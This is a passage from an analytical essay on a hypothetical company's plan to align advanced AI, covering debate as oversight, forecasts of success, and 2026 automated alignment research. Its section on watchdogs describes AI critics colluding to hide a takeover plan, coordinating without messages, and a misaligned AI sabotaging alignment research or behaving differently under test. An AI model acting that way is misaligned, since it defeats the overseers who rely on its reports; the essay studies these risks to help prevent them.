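Training can also amplify a trait that earns no reward itself but happens to accompany well-rewarded answers. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this effect with an equation from evolutionary biology. A penalty for deception might therefore change other traits that Magma was not monitoring. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training could favour, and calls it "far from certain" that any of them will arise. Magma would have to measure what its own AIs respond to before relying on penalties.

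### Debate

When one AI accuses another of lying, someone has to decide which to believe. In a debate, AIs argue for different answers and a human, perhaps with AI help, chooses between them. Karnofsky considers the reliability of these judgements one of the main uncertainties in his plan. He adds that if people were overwhelmed by disputes they could not settle, that would at least be good evidence of a serious problem. Lifland and Charlotte are more pessimistic than he is.

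The hope behind debate is that a debater who knows where the other side has gone wrong can point to the faulty step, so the judge has to check only that step and not the whole argument. In the mathematical version, this lets a judge settle questions far too hard for the judge alone. But that version assumes that the judge reasons perfectly, and debates between humans do not reliably favour the truth. Lifland and Charlotte think real judges are so far from perfect that we can learn little from the mathematical version.

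One reply is that juries usually reach the right answer after hearing two opposing sides. Lifland and Charlotte answer that people in court may be less deceptive and more risk-averse than an AI that single-mindedly pursues a goal. They are also unsure that this adversarial system works better than the one in many civil-law countries, where a judge investigates the case directly. They cite weak evidence that the adversarial system works better when both sides know the facts, and that an investigating judge works better when one side has private information. An AI accused of deception may well know things about its own aims that nobody else does, so this evidence, though weak, favours investigation.

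They grant that debate may suit some questions, such as whether an AI's internal state shows that it intends to kill people later. But four early experiments and analyses had not encouraged them:

- *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* tested a method of judging each step separately and found it brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.
- *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* described how a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.
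- *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* reported the result in its title.
- *AI-Written Critiques Help Humans Notice Flaws* was meant to be encouraging. The critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries, but the essay's objection is that nobody had shown that they helped people tell better summaries from worse ones.

Later experiments were more favourable. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had AIs debate questions about a text that the judges could not read. The debates raised human judges' accuracy from 60% with no help to 88%, and AI judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%. However, the judges could see which quotations from the text were genuine, and Magma's supervisors may have no evidence as reliable to check.

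Theorists have also made progress on hidden errors. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) propose a new form of debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then challenges an estimate as too high or too low, and the process repeats on a smaller claim. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover cannot show to be wrong, so it no longer has to find the hidden error.

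This works only if the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. For example, if an argument has 1,000 independent steps that must all be right, and each has a 99.9% chance of being right, the whole argument has a 37% chance. At 99.99% per step, it has a 90% chance. We can't expect any debater to tell these two cases apart by looking at single steps, so the guarantee does not cover such arguments. Nobody knows how many of the arguments that Magma cares about are like this.

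The judge could also fail if it is much less capable than the AI it oversees. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) considered an AI overseeing another that was 400 points stronger on a scale like the one used for chess ratings. They estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9% and 14% of the time in three other oversight games.

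Under the penalty calculation, a judge who is right 88% of the time about both honest and deceptive acts could deter deception that is rewarded up to about 54 times as much as honesty, while a judge who is right 51.7% of the time could not deter deception rewarded even 1.2 times as much. Debate can therefore be useful without being close to perfect, but the judge's accuracy has to stay well above chance as the debaters become more capable than the judge. The evidence since 2022 weakens the essay's case against debate more for present AIs than for the very advanced ones that were its main concern.

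### Why the watchdogs might keep quiet

A good judge helps only if some AI reports the problem. Karnofsky worries about what he calls advanced collusion, in which AIs that are meant to check one another cooperate against their human supervisors. Suppose an AI proposes a plan that would end with AIs in control, and Magma asks several others to criticise it. One critic sees the danger, but also sees that the AIs in control could later benefit it in return for its silence, for example by rebuilding it or giving it a great deal of reward. A weaker critic may miss this incentive, but it is likely to miss the danger too.

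The AIs might arrange this through hidden messages, or they might not need to, because they already want the same thing. Karnofsky therefore thinks a lot depends on whether their goals are indexical, meaning about the AI's own state or possessions. An AI that wants to own many paperclips gains little from a takeover that happens after its shutdown, but one that wants the world to contain many paperclips might accept its own shutdown to bring that about.

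Lifland and Charlotte add a second distinction, about how AIs make decisions. Two similar critics in separate rooms might each have to decide whether to report a dangerous plan. Under causal decision theory, a critic considers only what its choice will cause. Its silence can't make the other critic silent, so it may as well report the plan and collect the reward. A critic that follows evidential decision theory also considers what its choice is evidence of. Since the two think alike, if one stays silent, the other probably will too, so they can collude without communicating.

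Combining the two distinctions gives six cases. The essay lists the most promising remedies for each, on the assumption that the AIs consistently maximise some goal:

| | Causal | Evidential, but only about similar AIs | Evidential about all AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Indexical goals** | Shut the AIs down after each interaction; make them myopic; fix the total reward; cut communication | Commit to shutting them down; vary the AIs; make them myopic | Commit to shutting them down; make them myopic; vary the AIs |
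| **Goals about the world** | Vary the AIs; shut them down; make them myopic; fix the total reward; cut communication | Vary the AIs | Nothing promising without limiting the AIs' capabilities |

The bottom right case is the worst because each of the usual remedies fails. The threat of shutdown does not deter an AI that expects others to achieve its goal. Cutting communication does not help if the AIs can cooperate without it, and varying the AIs does not help if each one treats the choices of very different AIs as linked to its own. The same reasoning makes it unclear why varying the AIs appears as a remedy in the case above it. Lifland and Charlotte disagree about which decision theory AIs would follow, and they put no probabilities on the six cases.

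If the total reward is fixed, critics compete for shares of it. The essay suggests giving each critic a share equal to the number of flaws it finds divided by the combined total for all critics. If two critics report six flaws each, each gets half the reward. They would still get half each if they agreed to report only one flaw apiece, but either could then get two thirds by reporting a second. That would tempt a causal AI, but an evidential AI would expect a similar critic to do the same, leaving both with half again. This explains why the remedy appears only in the causal column. The rule also needs a judge who can tell real flaws from invented ones, or it will reward the critic that invents the most.

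Lifland and Charlotte also suggest giving AIs unrelated goals, so that none would sacrifice its own reward for another's. A commenter on the essay objected that such AIs can easily cooperate by choosing actions that help one and do not matter to the other. For example, an AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants bottles could both gain by taking resources from humans and dividing them. Only exactly opposed goals would rule this out, and it is unclear whether anyone could design them. The objection seems right, though the commenter thought that other techniques might keep collusion under control in the nearcast.

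Even without colluding, watchdogs can all fail to report a problem because they all overlook it. Ten watchdogs that each had an independent 50% chance of missing a problem would all miss it about once in a thousand times, but ten that always made the same mistakes would all miss it half the time. Karnofsky suggests training one model several times from different random starting points, and looking for versions that do well on well-understood cases but respond differently from one another where the best answer is unclear. He hopes that such versions might also have different goals and so find it harder to coordinate, although the commenter's objection applies here too.

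## The chance that the company succeeds

Magma's plan leaves out how to get from an AI that is safe enough to use to one that people could trust with the whole future. Karnofsky saw a danger in repeating the same process with more and more capable AIs. Each round might be safe only because supervisors could still keep up, so every round would bring a new risk of falling behind. Ten rounds with a 5% risk each would carry a 40% risk overall. He hoped that capable AIs would eventually build successors that posed no threat at all, but they might manage this only once they were extraordinarily capable, or never.

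### Trial and error

Lifland and Charlotte are "confused and skeptical" about relying on "hacky" alignment methods, which seem to work in practice without a theory of why. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group known for its pessimism about alignment, had argued that only a well-understood theory could solve the problem, just as nobody could steer a rocket to the moon without understanding orbits. Lifland and Charlotte share some of this intuition, but they are more hopeful that trial and error could help researchers find the theory. They think Magma's experiments should eventually aim at understanding value-alignment, though they admit this advice rests mostly on intuition.

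Their example is the Wright brothers, who made the first sustained, powered and controlled flights. Others had already built flying machines but had not solved the problem of control. The brothers studied existing aeronautics, built a wind tunnel to get better data, and flew each new glider as a kite first. They also thought hard about why flights went wrong. While testing gliders, they ran into a problem with banking: the rising wing produced more drag as well as more lift, which pulled the nose away from the turn. They worked out that a movable rudder would correct this effect, which pilots call adverse yaw.

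The Wright brothers' example shows that experiments can lead to understanding, but flight was an easier problem. In an interview in early 2023, Lifland said that trial and error might not make a much smarter AI reliable enough, and that such an AI might work against the people trying to control it. The brothers could learn from flying their glider as a kite because it behaved the same way with a pilot aboard. Magma can't assume that an AI that suspects it is being tested will behave the same way in real use. The brothers could also try again after a crash, while Magma might not be able to recover from a failure.

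### Lifland's 25%

Lifland gives Magma a 25% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe caused by AI. He is more than 95% confident that Magma would eventually need ambitious value-alignment to do so, and he adds up four ways of getting there:

- Theoretical insights that nobody has foreseen: 10%.
- Something like agent foundations, the attempt to build a mathematical theory of goal-directed reasoning: 5%.
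- A hacky solution that simply works, such as debate with some interpretability and adversarial training: 5%.
- AIs that improve interpretability until Magma can point an AI's planning directly at human values: 5%.

Adding the figures assumes that no two of these would succeed together. If they were independent, the total would be about 23%, so the assumption makes little difference. It matters more that 15 of the 25 percentage points come from theory and only 5 from a hacky method working by itself. Lifland expects AIs to help with all of the most promising routes. He doubts that Magma could hold off other dangerous AIs for more than a few years, but AIs that do research quickly might fit thousands or even millions of person-years of work into that time.

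Karnofsky gives no exact forecast, but Lifland guesses Karnofsky's would be about 50%. Lifland is more pessimistic for three reasons. He thinks advanced AI favours attackers over defenders, which makes it harder to buy time. He has less faith in hacky solutions without further theory. He also expects more difficulty in penalising deception and judging debates than Karnofsky does.

### Charlotte's 56%

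Charlotte assumes, for simplicity, that intent-alignment is enough. Magma would then need an AI that tries to do what its operators want, whether or not anyone could trust it with the whole future. She builds her forecast from four estimates:

- The chance that AI is intent-aligned by default, without months of alignment work: 10–60%.
- The chance that Magma has advanced and useful AI assistants: 50%.
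- The chance that Magma corrects a misaligned AI if it has these assistants: 50–90%.
- The chance that it does so without them: 10%.

Default alignment might be likely because obedience is easy to train, as it is in dogs, or because AIs follow rules of thumb that carry over well to new situations. But Charlotte did not see intent-alignment in the AI systems of 2022, and it seems a narrow target that most training does not reward.

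At the midpoint of each range, Magma has a 40% chance of correcting a misaligned AI (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) and a 61% chance of success overall (0.35 + 0.65 × 0.40). Charlotte's overall figure is lower, probably because she used Guesstimate, a spreadsheet program that treats ranges like these as lognormal unless the user changes the setting. A lognormal distribution gives more weight to the lower part of a range, so the average chance of default alignment falls from 35% to about 28%, and the chance of correcting a misaligned AI falls to 39%. The overall chance of success is then 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.39, or 56%.

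AI assistants matter much more. On Charlotte's numbers, Magma's chance of success is about 77% with them and 36% without.

### Why the forecasts differ

The two forecasts are 31 points apart, and a little over half of the gap comes from default alignment, the possibility that ordinary training happens to produce an aligned AI. Lifland lists no such path. Without it, Charlotte's forecast would be 39%, 17 points lower. Their different targets could account for the other 14 points. If intent-alignment led to a good future only 64% of the time, Charlotte's 39% would become 25%, matching Lifland's forecast. Neither Lifland nor Charlotte makes this calculation, and they may also disagree about how easily Magma could correct a misaligned AI.

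Karnofsky suspected that people disagree about alignment because some think many things must fail before there is a disaster, while others think many things must go right to prevent one. He found neither picture clearly correct. He thought default alignment was unlikely, but that if it held, the situation would look good almost regardless of anything else, because Magma could find bad behaviour and train it away without worrying that the AI was only pretending to improve. If AIs became far more capable than their supervisors, however, almost nothing would help. Some people had told him that Magma could avoid such a gap by running a powerful algorithm on little computing power, so that each AI was only slightly more capable than the last trusted one. He found this plausible and knew of no good reply.

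Lifland's omission of default alignment is hard to defend completely. His more demanding target makes default alignment less likely, but even a 10% chance of it would raise his forecast to 32.5%.

Both authors also give a range, 10–50% for Lifland and 42–78% for Charlotte. Each is 90% confident that their own forecast, rather than the true chance of success, would fall in that range after a few months of full-time thought. Neither author adjusted their forecast in light of anyone else's opinion. The ranges overlap only between 42% and 50%, so a few months of separate thought would probably not have brought the authors into agreement.

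### How much difference the work makes

Lifland and Charlotte also estimate how much the chance of success would fall if half of the people working on AI risk, weighted by talent, disappeared. They would rather know the effect of doubling the effort, but they find it easier to imagine losing work than adding it. They measure the loss as a share of the original chance of success. For example, if risk rises from 20% to 25%, the chance of success falls from 80% to 75%, a loss of 6.25%.

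Lifland estimates the chance at 3%, with a range of 0.5–10%, which would raise the risk in his forecast from 75% to 75.75%. Charlotte's estimate is 0.4%, with a range of 0.1–2%, which would raise the risk from 44% to about 44.2%. These changes are small, but if a catastrophe killed all of the roughly 8 billion people alive, they would amount to about 60 million and 18 million expected deaths. Not every existential catastrophe would kill everyone, though, and Lifland later put the chance that a misaligned AI would do so at less than 50%.

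Lifland raised his estimate while writing the essay because he came to think a large alignment effort would be important in the final months. He kept it low because he thinks success depends mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be, which nobody controls. Still, 3% seems low given his four paths, since each requires research to succeed. The two estimates are most consistent if AIs do most of that research, or if the remaining people would find the same ideas slightly later. But in the nearcast Magma has less than two years, so a short delay could matter.

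Political will may make a much bigger difference than the number of researchers. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7% with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and at 75% with almost no dedicated effort. Magma's situation is somewhere in between. Greenblatt's plans also include one in which the US government secures one to three years and another in which a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months.

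In early 2023 Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher at Redwood Research, estimated a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover if companies followed a plan much like Magma's and deployed transformative AI within ten years. This seems to imply a much better chance of success than Lifland or Charlotte gives, but Shlegeris was answering a narrower question. He was concerned with a transition of one or two years, after which trustworthy AIs would have to look after human interests, while Lifland's forecast also counts later failures to achieve a flourishing future. Shlegeris still called the risk totally unacceptable and regretted having sounded relaxed about it. He thought coordination, a slower final stage and much better evidence of safety might reduce it to about 1%.

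### Lifland's later views

In the 2023 interview, Lifland put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 at 35–40%, about half the risk he had given for the nearcast. The estimate is lower partly because transformative AI might not arrive by 2070, and he had also said he might be more optimistic if it took longer to arrive. He still expected researchers to need theoretical insight, but they might not find it in time by themselves, so he favoured starting with experiments and using AIs to help. He wanted researchers to produce the most advanced alignment failures they could in existing systems, turn them into benchmarks, and then try to solve them.

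*AI 2027*, which Lifland wrote with Daniel Kokotajlo and others in 2025, has two endings. In both, a leading company finds signs that its AI is sabotaging alignment research, while a Chinese rival is only months behind. In the first ending, the company carries on and loses control. In the second, it slows down and switches to a safer way of building AI, which works, though its staff have too little time to be sure beforehand that it will.

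In episode 50 of the AXRP podcast, recorded earlier but released in August 2026, Lifland explained why the better ending relies so much on luck. He and his co-authors had tried to write an ending that would still go well if a pause of two or three months was not enough to solve alignment. They could not make it realistic because a longer pause required governments to act in ways they found hard to believe. Their difficulty suggests that Magma's deadline is as serious a problem as its methods, though it does not prove that no realistic path exists.

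Lifland also told AXRP that he was "generally confused" about the chance that alignment would go well. He had worked on a simple model in which this chance depends on how much computing power a company uses for alignment and how good its leaders' decisions are. But he thought the main difficulty was working out which goals a particular training process could produce, and how far tests and corrections would narrow them down. Without that, a more detailed model would not be very useful. His 25% has the same weakness, because its four parts are rough judgements made without a method for working this out.

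### AI help in 2026

Researchers have since tried something close to what Lifland wanted in 2023. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten failures, including deception and flattery. The agents could measure their progress on public benchmarks and had to preserve the model's general abilities. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not seen, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

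Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to work on the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the AI agents' methods. On deception, Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap in safety, compared with 20% for the humans. Eight hours is a short time for alignment research, so the comparison may understate what people could do. But Chen and colleagues found that the agents did no better when they started from human ideas.

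In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a problem even closer to Magma's, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents again did better than human researchers. These results make it more likely that Magma would have the assistants in Charlotte's forecast. They don't justify raising that forecast all the way to 77%, because the agents in both studies could measure whether an idea had worked, while most of Lifland's hope rests on theoretical insights, which are much harder to score.

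AIs have done worse at judging research. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two safety proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, 60% is only just distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and another scored below it. Magma could therefore have thousands of AIs doing research and still depend on a few people to decide which of the AIs' ideas were worth pursuing.

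The company would also have to trust the AIs doing the work. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI does the alignment research and aligns its successor to itself. Lifland said on the podcast AXRP that this AI probably puts at least a thousand times as much effort into the job as human researchers could. Its task might also be easier, because it may only need to pass on goals that training has already produced once, while humans are trying to instil different ones.

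Hacky solutions may also work only in situations like those used in training. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported some encouraging exceptions in *Teaching Claude Why*. Training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training them directly on cases like those in the test improved their test scores, but not their results in separate audits. In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

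The contrast within *Teaching Claude Why* suggests what kind of training carries over, which gives some support to Lifland and Charlotte's hope that experiments can lead to understanding. But researchers still need a separate test of whether the training has carried over.
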